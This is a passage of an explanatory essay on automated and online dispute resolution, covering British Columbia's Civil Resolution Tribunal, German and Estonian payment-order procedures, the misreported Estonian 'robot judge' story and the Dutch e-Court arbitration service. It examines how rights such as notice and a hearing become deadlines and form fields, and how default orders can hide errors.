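# How real automated and online courts have put procedural values into practice, and what that shows for AI judges

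## What automated and online courts are, and who decides in them

Automated and online courts are courts, tribunals, public agencies and private services that settle disputes partly or wholly through software. In British Columbia, Canada, people file small claims on a website and a human tribunal member decides them. In Germany, software turns a creditor's form into a court order to pay, and no judge looks at the case unless the debtor objects. On eBay, software takes a buyer's complaint about a missing parcel and tries to settle it before any employee is involved. In each case, somebody had to write down the procedure in advance, in far more detail than a court needs when a clerk or judge can fill the gaps.

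### The basic terms

Adjudication means making a binding decision about a dispute, or a person's legal entitlement, by applying rules to facts. A judge who orders a tenant to pay rent adjudicates, and so does an official who stops a pension. A mediator does not adjudicate, because the parties are free to refuse a settlement.

Online dispute resolution, or ODR, means handling a dispute mainly over the internet, whether a person or software decides it. Often nobody decides it, and the software helps the two sides settle instead. Rechtwijzer, a Dutch tool for divorcing couples, asked both partners questions and offered settlement options based on their answers. Smartsettle ONE, a negotiation app that some courts have piloted, also steers people towards a settlement. The Estonian judge Härmand (2023) looked at both tools in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*. She found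 a published account of how Rechtwijzer worked, but Smartsettle's makers advertised "five sophisticated algorithms" without identifying any of them.

In machine adjudication, software produces the decision, or a draft that usually becomes the decision. This only partly overlaps with online dispute resolution (ODR). A judge who hears a case by video is conducting an online proceeding, but no machine adjudication is involved. A benefits agency that calculates a debt by computer and posts a letter is adjudicating by machine, even though the recipient never sees a website. The lack of a courtroom hearing doesn't mean that a machine decided the case either. Estonian district courts handled 82.5% of their civil matters in writing in 2025, according to figures from Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry.

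Procedural values are the protections that parties are due in a fair process whatever the outcome: notice of the case, a hearing, reasons, a neutral decision-maker and an appeal. Even someone who owes the full amount of a debt is entitled to them. In Europe the main legal text is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time before an independent and impartial tribunal. Härmand concludes from the case law that the right to be heard starts with proper service of the claim (the formal delivery of the papers) and entails active participation, preferably oral, though a video link is enough. Contestability is a related term for the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. A right of appeal provides very little contestability if people cannot find it or afford to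 use it.

### How a right becomes a reply box

Value specification means stating a value precisely enough that a machine can act on it and others can test whether it did. Suppose the designer of a small-claims website has to honour the right to be heard. The designer gives the defendant a text box and fourteen days to fill it in, and the claimant wins if the box stays empty.

People who design automated court systems can easily treat time limits as a routine administrative detail. In the Estonian courts' yearbook for 2019, the software company Net Group sketched a future case system in which a judge accepts a claim and the software sends out a pre-filled ruling with "a standard time limit" for the response. The sketch leaves out how long that limit should be and when it starts to run.

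The programmer has to choose when the fourteen days start, and every choice favours somebody. Suppose the site sends its notice on 1 June, the notice arrives on 4 June, and the defendant, who has been in hospital, opens it on 20 June. If the deadline is counted from sending, it passed on 15 June, and if it is counted from arrival, it passed on 18 June. She still has time, until 4 July, only if it is counted from opening. Counting from sending protects claimants against people who avoid their post, while counting from opening protects the woman in hospital but also lets anyone stall a case indefinitely by leaving the notice unopened.

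Courts made choices of this kind long before they had computers, and some of the resulting rules are blunt. In June 2026 the Pärnu County Court published a notice, *Kohtu maksekäsuosakonna määruse kättetoimetamise teade* (2026), of an order against a hospital foundation over a principal debt of 25 euros. Under Estonian law the order counted as delivered fifteen days after the notice appeared, whether or not anyone at the hospital had read it.

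An empty response box might mean that the defendant admits the debt, that she never got the message, or that she got it and did not understand it. Software has to act on one of these readings. A default decision, which goes against a party because that party did not respond, treats silence much like an admission. Designers also have to decide whether the box accepts photographs or replies in another language, and whether "I dispute this" is enough or the defendant must give a ground the form recognises. Each of these choices shuts out some people who had something to say, and they are unlikely to be a random sample.

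Once the rule exists, an auditor can confirm from the logs that every defendant had fourteen days from delivery, but not that every defendant was heard. The fourteen days are a measurable proxy for being heard, which is what the law requires. A system can give every defendant the fourteen days while most of them never learn that they have been sued.

At a workshop in Tartu in March 2023, Estonian judges, officials and academics had a heated debate over how to translate procedural principles into algorithms (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023, *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice*). Much of the difficulty came before any coding, because the participants first had to settle what the principles mean. Some people see justice as an expression of human dignity and others as the efficient settling of disputes, and the two views lead to different ways of letting people reply. A good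 form may be enough if a hearing exists to get the facts right, but no form is enough if the hearing exists because a person facing a loss is owed another person's attention.

Writing it all down still has some merit. A Supreme Court judge at the same workshop remarked that human judges are black boxes too. A clerk who quietly gives one defendant an extra week and refuses another has also settled a question of value, and no one can audit that decision. The drawback of writing it all down is losing a clerk who could have noticed the hospital stay.

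### Who takes the decision

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares court AI in Brazil, China and the United States and sorts it by task: core judicial work such as research and drafting, court management, and dealings with the public. Sorting by task is sensible for someone running a court, but a person who has just lost a case will care more about who decided it. The systems now in use fall into five groups according to who decides.

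In some online courts, a person decides the case and does the work online. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, for example, a tribunal member reads the file and writes the decision. The tribunal's website affects what information reaches the member, which can matter a lot.

In other systems, software applies fixed rules. The German and Estonian orders for payment work this way. The court orders a debtor to pay when the creditor applies, and lifts the order or sends the case to trial if the debtor objects. Robodebt, the Australian government scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, also worked this way. None of this needs machine learning. Tanel Kerikmäe, who directs the law department at Tallinn University of Technology, told the university's website that such legal technology is "simply an automation of processes" and should not be called artificial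 intelligence. If anyone decides in such a system, it is whoever wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier and with no particular case in mind.

In a third arrangement, used in some Chinese courts, software retrieves similar cases and drafts a judgment for a judge to sign. In a newer version, a large language model writes the draft. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the AAA-ICDR, offer an AI arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review, and Ferrari and colleagues describe Brazilian courts building their own generative systems. This newer version should be grouped separately because a language model writes fluent reasons that look as if someone had weighed the case, while readers can recognize a filled-in template.

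Finally, a crowd can decide cases. Kleros, a private service built on a blockchain, draws jurors at random from people who have put down a deposit and pays those who vote with the majority.

It is hard to tell whether a machine is helping or deciding when its output is subject to human sign-off, a step in which a person must approve, change or reject what the machine produced. The person is formally the decision-maker, but whether that is true in practice depends on how often, and how freely, they depart from the draft. Härmand gives the example of Xiaozhi, a Chinese court assistant that people often call a robot judge. A judge operates it, but the descriptions Härmand read left her with the impression that the judge has little room to change the questions it asks. Even when a judge is free to change drafts, if they sign 99 out of 100 unchanged, the signatures alone can't show whether the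 drafts were good or the judge had stopped reading them.

| System | What it handles | Who takes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | Small claims, condominium disputes, some vehicle-accident claims | A tribunal member working online |
| Mahnverfahren, Germany | Debts that the debtor does not contest | Software applying fixed rules |
| Payment order, Estonia | Money claims up to 8,000 euros | Software applying fixed rules, with court staff checking jurisdiction and delivery |
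| Robodebt, Australia | Alleged welfare overpayments | Software applying a fixed formula |
| eBay's dispute system | Quarrels between buyers and sellers | Software applying the platform's rules, then eBay staff |
| Kleros | Disputes over online transactions and listings | A crowd of paid jurors |
| Similar-case software, China | Court cases that resemble earlier ones | A judge, working from the software's draft |
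| AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator, United States | Construction disputes on documents alone | A human arbitrator, working from a language model's draft |

No court in the table lets a machine assess a contested case and bind the parties with no person in between. For several years, many people around the world wrongly believed that Estonia had a court that did.

### Estonia's robot judge

On 25 March 2019 the American magazine Wired published Eric Niiler's article "Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So". On the news site Futurism, Tangermann's *Estonia is Building a "Robot Judge" to Help Clear Legal Backlog* repeated the main claim that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for small claims, whose decisions a human judge could revise. In July the Robotics Law Journal (2019) reported that the two parties to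 a dispute under 7,000 euros would upload their documents, the AI would issue a decision, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. It said that a pilot on contract disputes would start later that year and noted, correctly, that the project had yet to begin.

Other writers were less careful, and the story grew as they retold it. On 10 April, *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court* (Vasdani, 2019) turned a request for a design into an imminent launch. On 14 June, a Romanian newspaper published *Am fost acasă la primul judecător-robot al lumii!* (Archip, 2019), whose headline promised a visit to the home of the world's first robot judge. The report stated that AI was already deciding Estonia's simplest civil cases and that humans contested only 10% of them. In August, the German researcher Oehmer (2019) wrote that automated decision systems had recently come into use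 in Estonia for disputes of up to 6,400 euros. *Your Honor, AI*, in the Harvard International Review, said that the ministry had "developed and piloted" software to hear and decide small claims. By then the story had also entered debates in other countries, and MaltaToday's *I, Your Honour* used it to ask what robots might do for Malta's own small claims tribunal.

Somebody had probably confused Wired's imagined robot judge with Estonia's real payment order procedure, which Härmand dates to 2006. The robot judge was supposed to handle claims up to 7,000 euros, but 6,400 euros was the limit for payment orders until it rose to 8,000, as the law firm NJORD explained to its clients in *Uuest aastast on võimalik maksekäsu kiirmenetluses lahendada suuremaid nõudeid*. The 10% in the Romanian headline supports this explanation, because a share of contested cases has to come from actual cases, and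 the payment order procedure was the obvious source. The confusion is more striking because Archip had interviewed Velsberg, Kerikmäe and Härmand, who were all in a position to know the difference.

On 16 February 2022, almost three years after the Wired article, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a correction, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). It called the article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry said it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps and planned to automate the payment order procedure, which court officials were then running with software that generated and sent the documents.

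The first half of that denial looks solid, but the claim about ambition is harder to accept as stated. In the same statement, the ministry looks forward to automating procedural decisions "where possible", and in 2020 the Chief Justice, Villu Kõve, had said that AI might one day resolve some standard matters from beginning to end, with humans stepping in only for disputes or appeals. The ministry also did not explain why Velsberg had discussed adjusting the system after feedback from lawyers and judges. A fair guess is that some officials had talked about an idea and a reporter described it as a commissioned project, though it is also possible that one part of the government was more enthusiastic than another.

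The courts' own yearbook from the time fits this reading. In it, Net Group presented AI as a topic to start discussing and said explicitly that its proposals did not yet extend to automating decisions. At the 2023 workshop, some lower-court judges told Cantero Gamito and Gentile that they found printed paper more efficient than the court information system, which had recurrent glitches.

The correction spread less widely than the story. When Härmand searched for "robot judge" in January 2023, Google reported 58.9 million results. Ramadhan and Setiawati, in *Artificial Intelegent pada Sistem Peradilan*, an Indonesian law thesis that cites work from 2025, still describe Estonia as a country that has used AI for low-value claims. Niiler's article is among their sources. They also read Estonia's Courts Act as reserving judicial power to human judges, which might have led them to doubt the claim.

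The robot judge story rested on a headline and one man's comments. A reader in 2019 could have checked it without inside knowledge, because a real court procedure leaves records. Estonia's payment order has its own chapter in the Code of Civil Procedure and its own department, which the Estonian Courts' *Payment Orders Department* lists at Sadama 21 in Haapsalu. It also has annual statistics, with 31,120 applications in 2025 by Luha's count.

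### What Estonia uses in 2026

Most of the AI in Estonian courts does clerical work. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), a speech-recognition system called Salme transcribes hearings with a few seconds' delay and about 92% accuracy, and clerks then correct the text. Another program, Krat, removes personal data from judgments. Early on it misidentified names and addresses, so court staff had to review its output. An assistant that summarises single documents is being tested.

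Estonia's judiciary plans to go further. Under its development plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would manage simpler procedures and help draft decisions, while judges would keep final responsibility. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a slide presentation by Lauri, an adviser in the ministry's courts division, lists initial drafts of judgments as a next step and includes a slide on estimating the probable outcome of a case. If Estonia carries out these plans, it will join the courts where a judge signs what software has drafted, which is still far from what Wired described.

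The payment order remains the closest thing Estonia has to a robot judge. For this and every other system in the table, it matters what the designers wrote down, what they left out and who noticed. The payment order's designers specified a ceiling, a form and a chance for the debtor to object, but no check that a lender had assessed the borrower responsibly, although judges must make that check in consumer-credit disputes. Judges noticed the gap when they saw the claims coming in, and the courts stopped processing such claims as payment orders, according to ERR News in *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Another omission remains. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that the official description states that a case is on an expedited track, but does not expressly state that the first decision comes semi-automatically from a computer.

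## How a complaint becomes a structured claim

Estonia's designers left a check on lenders out of the payment order. Similar gaps can arise as soon as somebody decides what a form will ask. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) is a useful example of this early stage, because a person decides its contested cases and the software matters most before then, when it turns a complaint into a claim.

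The tribunal opened in 2016 for strata (condominium) disputes, and a year later it began taking small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. It now also handles some vehicle-accident claims, disputes in societies and cooperatives, and complaints about intimate images shared without consent. *Civil Revolution* (Sykes, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) explains that in most of these cases the parties have to represent themselves unless the tribunal makes an exception. A lawyer can still advise them, but many people will have only a website to help them work out what kind of legal problem they have.

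### The question tree

Everyone applying to the Civil Resolution Tribunal must start with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous questionnaire. It offers legal information and tools such as template letters. It also "will classify your issue", according to the tribunal's *Solution Explorer* page, and supplies the matching application form.

The Explorer is an expert system, software that stores specialists' knowledge as rules and applies them to a user's answers. *Creating New Pathways to Justice Using Simple Artificial Intelligence* (Thompson, 2015) sets out a conceptual design for such a system. Thompson was then a lawyer for the province's justice ministry, which was building one for an online tribunal. In this design, each rule has the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and the user's click supplies the condition. The finished Explorer may differ in its details.

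Thompson's example is a college student who can't repay a payday loan. On the first screen, she chooses loans or debts from a list of dispute types that also includes purchases, injuries, employment and personal property. That choice brings up a question about whether she is collecting a debt or someone is collecting one from her. She then answers questions about whether she disputes the debt, whether it has gone to a collection agency and whether she can pay. The system classifies her case as small claims, and her as a debtor who accepts the debt, is not in collections and has trouble repaying. It then gives her a budget calculator and a letter to the lender proposing smaller payments.

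The software never weighs anything. Some expert systems draw a conclusion from several stored answers, but Thompson chose to ask one question at a time, partly because legal concepts have an "open texture", meaning that no definition settles every borderline case. (One strata dispute reached British Columbia's Court of Appeal over whether an inflatable hot tub was "patio furniture".) A question tree leaves the user to judge these borderline cases. The student has to decide whether she disputes the debt. She did borrow the money, so she may honestly click that she doesn't, even if the lender has added fees it had no right to charge. The menu includes an option for people who accept a debt but dispute something about it, though she can choose it only if she already knows there is something to dispute.

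Thompson expected that some problems would not fit, so the screens include the option "My problem is not listed here". Users who choose it see an explanation and then the same question again, in case they misread it. After that, the system could offer a text box, and staff could read the entry and add the missing rule. This is a sensible fix, but it depends on users noticing that no listed problem matches theirs, and if they pick the closest one instead, staff get no sign that it was wrong.

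Whether the Explorer counts as artificial intelligence depends on how one defines the term. Thompson called it "simple" artificial intelligence. An account published by The Legal Education Foundation, whose writer watched Thompson demonstrate the Explorer, calls it a decision tree that "does not involve artificial intelligence". Senior tribunal members approve its content. The development team also took care over the wording. According to HiiL's *The Case of British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), a case study by the tribunal's former chair, Shannon Salter, the team at first spent a lot of time speculating about what users wanted. It then began testing with the most vulnerable users, and tried the prototype mainly on advocates for groups such as new immigrants and people with disabilities.

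### From the form to the decision

A person who still has a problem after using the Explorer fills in an application. The paper version for small claims, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Dispute Application* (2020), is ten pages long, with required fields and character limits that include spaces. In 2022, applying cost 125 dollars, plus another 100 if the case needed a decision, with a waiver for people on low incomes. Staff check that the tribunal has the power to hear the claim. The respondent then receives a Dispute Notice, which defines the issues, and must reply by a deadline.

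If the respondent replies, the two sides can negotiate on a confidential online platform without help from staff. Sykes and colleagues note that very few disputes end at this stage. In the next stage, facilitation, a case manager hears both versions and tries to help the parties reach an agreement, which the tribunal can turn into an enforceable order. If that fails, the parties upload their evidence and arguments, and a tribunal member decides the case, usually from the written file but sometimes after a video hearing.

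Human members, not the "expert system", decide cases at the online Civil Resolution Tribunal. The provincial government appoints these members, who decide contested cases and make the orders against people who never reply. According to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), the tribunal closed 6,928 disputes in the year to March 2025, and members gave final decisions in 1,598 of them, or 23%.

The tribunal's backlog also shows how much of the work people do. Its website can take in thousands of extra complaints at almost no cost, but its eighteen members can't read that many extra files. The tribunal received 8,806 applications that year, 13% more than the year before. The average time to resolve a dispute rose to 277 days, from 208 the year before and 150 the year before that. The tribunal blames rising volumes and a shortage of staff and members. The median small claim took 198 days, compared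 with the 57 that Salter reported in 2022. The backlog has kept growing. A monthly table that the Civil Resolution Tribunal published in 2026 adds up to 9,874 open disputes, compared with 8,044 in March 2025.

### The three-quarters who never file

People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in 2024/25. In its annual report, the Civil Resolution Tribunal says that 25% of these uses led to a claim, and infers that many of the other users settled their problems on their own. Some surely did, since a template letter can be enough to get a deposit back. Helping people settle early is one of the tribunal's purposes.

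However, the 25% figure is less reliable than it looks. It equals the year's 8,806 applications divided by the 35,146 uses of the Explorer. The Explorer is anonymous, and nothing in the annual report indicates that anyone tracked individual users from the questionnaire to the form. Someone who uses it on three evenings is counted three times. The tribunal also invites people to use the Explorer when someone has made a claim against them, and those people were never going to file one over that dispute. If half of the year's claims each led one respondent to use the Explorer, that would account for about 4,400 uses, or a sixth of those that supposedly ended without a claim.

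The average also hides large differences between types of dispute, which come out when the same division is done for each.

| Type of dispute, 2024/25 | Explorer uses | Applications | Applications per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 20,596 | 5,737 | 28 |
| Strata | 6,776 | 977 | 14 |
| Vehicle injuries, accidents from April 2019 to April 2021 | 1,780 | 1,338 | 75 |
| Accident benefits and responsibility | 3,970 | 451 | 11 |
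| Societies and cooperatives | 909 | 81 | 9 |
| Intimate images | 1,115 | 222 | 20 |
| All | 35,146 | 8,806 | 25 |

An exploration that ends without a claim doesn't necessarily mean the problem was solved. Explorations of condominium disputes lead to claims far less often than explorations of vehicle accidents. Condominium owners may be better at settling their own disputes, but there are more ordinary explanations. Vehicle-accident claims are the main category in which parties may have a lawyer without asking permission, and a lawyer may open the Explorer only to reach the form. A condominium owner with a noisy neighbour may read about the process and decide that living with the noise is easier.

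The figure would also be 25% if people had given up, for example because the questions confused them, they saw the fee, or they heard that a decision might take most of a year. Thompson had warned about this kind of inference in the design paper, writing that people often take low trial rates as a sign of high settlement rates, when many cases end because the defendant never answers or the claimant abandons them.

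Filed claims that never reach adjudication can also be mistaken for settlements. When the tribunal was new, about 15% of small claims reached adjudication, and The Legal Education Foundation concluded that as many as 85% ended through negotiation or mediation. The tribunal's later figures make that hard to believe, because default and non-compliance decisions accounted for 39% of small claims in 2018/19. The annual report still counts agreements and withdrawals together, on the grounds that many people withdraw once they have settled. The monthly table from 2026 separates the two, with 22 small claims resolved by agreement and 232 withdrawn. Some of those 232 applicants had probably been paid and others had probably given up, but the table doesn't distinguish between them.

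The most direct way to find out whether users settled or gave up is to ask them. The Explorer could invite users to leave an email address, and three months later the tribunal could write to a random sample of those who had not filed to ask whether the problem was over, on what terms, and why they had not filed. Logs would help a little, since a user who downloads the template letter and never returns is more likely to have settled than one who leaves at the third question, though neither is proof. An experiment would be better still. The tribunal could offer a randomly chosen group of users a phone call from staff, or a waived fee, and see whether more of them applied than in the group without the offer. If so, some people in the second group had unresolved complaints but were put off by the process.

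None of the existing surveys can do this. The tribunal surveys only people in disputes that have been filed, and in 2024/25 it got 487 replies to about 11,000 invitations. Sykes and colleagues independently surveyed 49 users in 2019 and concluded that on balance the tribunal had improved access to justice, although almost a third of respondents found the system difficult and confusing. The respondents were volunteers who had used the tribunal for their own problems, and most answered online, so the survey probably missed people who struggle with websites. Information about the ordinary courts is no better. Sykes and colleagues cite a 2015 attempt to find out what happened to civil cases that were filed in British Columbia's Supreme Court but never reached trial, which failed because of gaps in the records.

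### Other places a questionnaire can lead

The same technique can serve different purposes, depending on how the answers are used. A2J Author, a tool from the Chicago-Kent College of Law, lets people build online interviews that fill in court documents. Thompson saw such tools as ways to guide people into the existing court process. A good interview helps people complete the form properly, but its questions still follow the court's categories.

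Rechtwijzer used its questionnaire to move divorcing couples towards an agreement. The Dutch Legal Aid Board built Rechtwijzer with a partner organisation, and by 2015 it combined diagnosis of the problem with information, referrals and self-help tools. Jelle van Veenen, who worked on it, observed that writing to the other side could make users think about the conflict from both points of view. A court has little reason to encourage that in an intake form, since it needs to know what the applicant wants and on what grounds. A questionnaire for couples can also record what each person cares about most, which may be very useful in a negotiation even if a judge has no use for it.

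People in a negotiation can return to something the questionnaire missed if both are willing. In a tribunal, the opening document has legal effect, and going back is much harder.

### What reaches the tribunal member

Varinder Singh Bajwa took his car to a garage in March 2023 with an oil leak, paid for a repair, and found that the car still leaked. In his Dispute Notice he asked for the 2,390.14 dollars he had paid, plus a 75-dollar fee for registering the loan that covered it. In later written submissions, he raised the claim to 6,293.18 dollars to include lost wages, more loan costs, a refund of his car insurance and cleaning the oil off his driveway. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Bajwa v. Arvid’s Automotive Repairs Ltd* (2024), the member, Alison Wake, declined to consider the additions. The purpose of the notice is to inform the other side of the claims it has to answer, and the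 new total was also above the tribunal's 5,000-dollar limit. Excluding the additions did not change the outcome, because Bajwa lost for lack of expert evidence that the garage had done poor work.

Members apply the same rule to small sums. In another case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal refused to consider a claim of $213.70 for LED lights because a late claim undermines facilitation and leaves the other party without a proper chance to respond. This is a good reason, grounded in the right to be heard. But the rule also holds applicants to what they wrote at the start, when they may have known least about their own case.

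Wake was more generous about the law. Bajwa had never used the words "breach of contract" or "negligence", but Wake read his complaint as raising both and tested it against each. A human reader can do this when the file contains the relevant facts, even if the person has mislabelled the claim or not named it. Courts expect tribunals to do some of this. A judge sent one strata case back partly because the tribunal had relied on an owner's mistaken first response when the rest of the evidence contradicted it. People can also misclassify a claim. Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. Court of Appeal quashes tribunal decision* reports that the tribunal described one claim as a "typical" dispute about a sunroom, but the Court of Appeal found that it raised questions of tort and reputation.

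All of these repairs work only if something has reached the file. The categories offered at intake limit which arguments the decision-maker sees, especially for people whom the questionnaire directs to something other than a claim. Thompson's student clicks that she does not dispute the debt, so she leaves with a letter proposing smaller payments. If the lender overcharged her, no tribunal member will find that out from the letter.

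## Notice, silence and default orders

If the student in Thompson's example falls behind on the smaller payments, her lender can apply for a court order, and in several European countries software will prepare it. She can stop the order by objecting. If she doesn't, it's quite possible that no judge will ever ask whether the lender's extra fees were lawful.

The most heavily automated court procedures deal with debts like hers. Lawyers call these debts uncontested, whether the debtor accepts the claim or never saw the papers. Deciding these cases takes little computing, because the software only has to award what the creditor asked for. The hard part is choosing how to treat a debtor who doesn't respond, and the designers make that choice before any case arrives.

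### Orders for payment in Estonia and Germany

Estonian payment orders are limited to 8,000 euros, including interest and fees. The one court department that issues these orders handled about half of the country's civil cases in 2022, according to the Estonian Ministry of Justice. The creditor applies electronically and briefly describes the claim and the evidence, but doesn't have to send any documents, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*. If the application meets the requirements, the court sends the debtor a proposal for payment.

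The debtor then has 15 days to object, or 30 if the proposal was sent abroad. She doesn't have to give reasons. If she objects, the case becomes an ordinary lawsuit, unless the creditor has asked the court to drop it instead. If she admits part of the debt, the court orders her to pay that part and hears the rest. If she neither pays nor objects, the court orders her to pay the full amount. Härmand points out that this computer-generated order is a final decision, which creditors can enforce like any other judgment.

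This design is generous to a debtor who receives and understands the proposal, because she can stop the process with one sentence. It is much harsher on a debtor who misses the deadline. She has another 15 days to appeal against the order, but she can argue only that the proposal reached her late through no fault of her own, that a good reason beyond her control kept her from objecting, or that the claim was clearly unfounded or broke the rules of the procedure.

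Debtors can't use the ground about late delivery if they received the proposal electronically, or in person against a signature. The drafters evidently considered a message in an electronic inbox as good as a signature on paper. Someone who never checks that inbox has to show a good reason for missing the deadline. The woman in hospital, from the earlier example about time limits, would probably succeed, but a man who had stopped opening official messages because they frightened him probably wouldn't.

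An Estonian order may face another check if the creditor tries to enforce it elsewhere in the European Union. Under the EU rules that Härmand describes, a debtor can ask the foreign court to refuse to recognise a default judgment if the papers didn't reach her in time to arrange a defence. She loses this protection if she could have challenged the judgment in the country that issued it and didn't. Härmand adds that a foreign judge might also refuse recognition if the original court's use of AI was too opaque for the trial to be fair.

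The courts' website doesn't expressly mention that software produces the order, so Härmand had to infer this by what she calls "an educated guess". Debtors who don't know this may think a proposal from a court means someone there has examined the claim, and so see little point in objecting.

Germany's payment order procedure, the Mahnverfahren, has run on computers since the 1980s. The Code of Civil Procedure requires the first order to state that the court has not checked whether the creditor is entitled to the money. The debtor has two weeks to object, again without giving reasons. If she objects, either side can have the case moved to a court that will hear it in full. If she does not, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, and she has another two weeks to object once that order is delivered.

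A German debtor therefore has to miss two letters before she loses the case for good. The second letter is a simple safeguard against the first getting lost, but it helps much less if the creditor has an old address, since both letters will probably go there. German law also bars creditors from using the procedure if the first order could reach the debtor only by public notice.

The same code bars lenders from using the Mahnverfahren for consumer loans whose effective annual interest rate was more than twelve percentage points above the official base rate when the parties signed the contract. Software can easily compare the two rates, although it can't tell from a form whether the lender behaved responsibly. The interest rate is a crude proxy for responsible lending, because a low-interest loan to somebody who could never repay it will still pass. But the rule keeps some of the worst loans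 out of a procedure in which nobody reads the contract.

Estonia's payment order had no comparable filter. Since the courts stopped using it for consumer credit, lenders have asked for clear, automatic checks on responsible lending, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. Such checks would be harder to write than an interest-rate cap, because whether a loan was responsible depends on the borrower's income and other debts at the time, and a form that requires no documents doesn't collect that information.

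### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose creditors file 1,000 claims, 100 of them unfounded, perhaps because the debtor has already paid or the company has the wrong person. Suppose also that 40% of the people with a good defence reply, compared with 15% of the others, because they have more reason to answer.

| | Debtor replies | Debtor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfounded claims | 40 | 60 | 100 |
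| Well-founded claims | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All claims | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

If every silent debtor loses, the court makes 825 default orders, and 60 of them (7.3%) are for money the debtor doesn't owe. The system records no error in these 60 cases, because the notices went out on time and the orders match the creditors' forms.

The result depends heavily on the 40% reply rate among people with a good defence. If 80% of them replied, only 20 of 785 default orders would be unfounded, or 2.5%. If they replied no more often than anyone else, the share would be 10%. A court can't tell from its overall reply rate which of these is closest to the truth. The overall rate in the example is 17.5%, but it would be the same if 17.5% of debtors replied both among those with a good defence and among those without one, and then 82 or 83 unfounded claims would become orders.

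Contested cases are also a poor guide to how many claims are unfounded. In the example, 10% of all claims are unfounded, but among the 175 that reach a judge, 40 are, or 23%. A judge who sees only contested cases will think creditors are less reliable than they are, and an official who handles only defaults may never come across a mistake.

A court could look for the missing errors by auditing 200 default orders chosen at random. It would require the creditors to produce the contracts and payment records, and try to contact the debtors by some means other than the original letter. If 7.3% of orders were wrong, the sample should include about fifteen of them. The court would be unable to find some debtors, which would also be useful to know, since it had assumed that they received its notice.

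A large share of people stay silent even in ordinary courts. In England and Wales, roughly nine in ten county court judgments in recent years have been default judgments. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, default and non-compliance decisions fell from 39% of small claims in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25. Clearer notices might explain the fall, but so might a different mix of claims or a backlog that gives respondents longer to come forward.

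The tribunal approved 73 of 83 requests (88%) to cancel decisions of this kind, which suggests that many of the people who asked had a decent reason for their silence. That rate can't be extended to people who never asked. They may include many who owed the money and some who still don't know that there is an order against them.

### e-Court

In the Netherlands, a private company applied the same approach to tens of thousands of consumer debts. e-Court began in 2009 as an online arbitration service. Arbitration is a private substitute for court that both parties are supposed to have agreed to use. From 2014 e-Court took only debt claims. It handled 20,000 of them in 2017 and expected more than 40,000 in 2018, according to Netjes and Lodder's *e-Court* (2019). By January 2018, 94% of Dutch health insurers had put an e-Court clause in their standard terms. Health insurance is compulsory in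 the Netherlands, so people could hardly avoid the clause by choosing another insurer.

e-Court attracted creditors mainly by its price. According to van Gelder in *Online Dispute Resolution*, it charged 85 euros per claim, while a company suing in the ordinary court paid 476 euros for most claims above 500 euros. Below 500 euros the ordinary court was cheaper, because a creditor who used e-Court also had to pay a court for permission to enforce the award. e-Court was not clearly faster. It promised an award within eight weeks, while research from 2012 cited by van Gelder found that creditors got default judgments from the ordinary courts after 26 days on average.

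Much of that time was a waiting period. Under Dutch consumer law, a company that relies on an arbitration clause in its standard terms must give the customer at least a month to choose the ordinary court instead. e-Court's procedure began with a letter telling the customer about the claim and this choice. If the month passed without an objection, the case opened online at nine on a Monday morning, and the customer had until five on Friday to respond. If she responded, there was a second week of argument and a human arbitrator decided. If she didn't, she lost, unless the claim seemed clearly unlawful or unfounded.

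A seven-step program produced the default award. It identified the parties and confirmed that e-Court had the power to decide and that the procedure had followed e-Court's rules. It then selected a template and a verdict, produced the signed award and checked that the claim was not unjust or unlawful. In this last step, it looked for anomalies such as very old debts, unusually high claims, or a series of tiny claims that might be running up costs. A human arbitrator had reviewed the company's standard terms beforehand. Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so e-Court issued the automated awards in the name of an arbitrator who made random checks.

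Only 12% of defendants replied. If that share held for the 20,000 claims in 2017, about 17,600 people lost without answering. Most of them had already accepted the arbitration clause by not objecting to the insurer's new terms, and had given up the ordinary court by not choosing it within the month allowed. They then lost the case by not replying within the five-day deadline.

Dutch judges had already disagreed with e-Court about when silence counts as acceptance. In 2011 a court refused to enforce an award where the contract did not mention arbitration and the debtor had merely ignored e-Court's letter, because "inaction is simply not equal to implied acceptance". A year later the same court enforced an award under a clause that the company had added after the customer signed. The court treated the customer's failure to oppose the new terms after receiving them as implied acceptance. The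 two rulings can be reconciled, but I doubt many customers would see much difference between ignoring a letter and ignoring an update to their insurance terms.

The design also made it slightly awkward to leave the online procedure. Defendants who did nothing stayed in it. In its letter, e-Court mentioned the right to choose the ordinary court under the fifth point, and told defendants to exercise it by writing to GGN, the bailiffs' organisation that was collecting the debt for the other side. In practice GGN accepted emails too.

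### The charges against e-Court, and the defence

In January 2018, debt advisers published a report urging an end to what they called commercial justice. The magazine De Groene Amsterdammer and the television programme Nieuwsuur ran critical investigations at the same time. Frits Bakker, chairman of the Council for the Judiciary, also criticised e-Court, calling it an opaque black box. Only four months earlier, he had predicted that a robot judge could work quickly, efficiently and cheaply.

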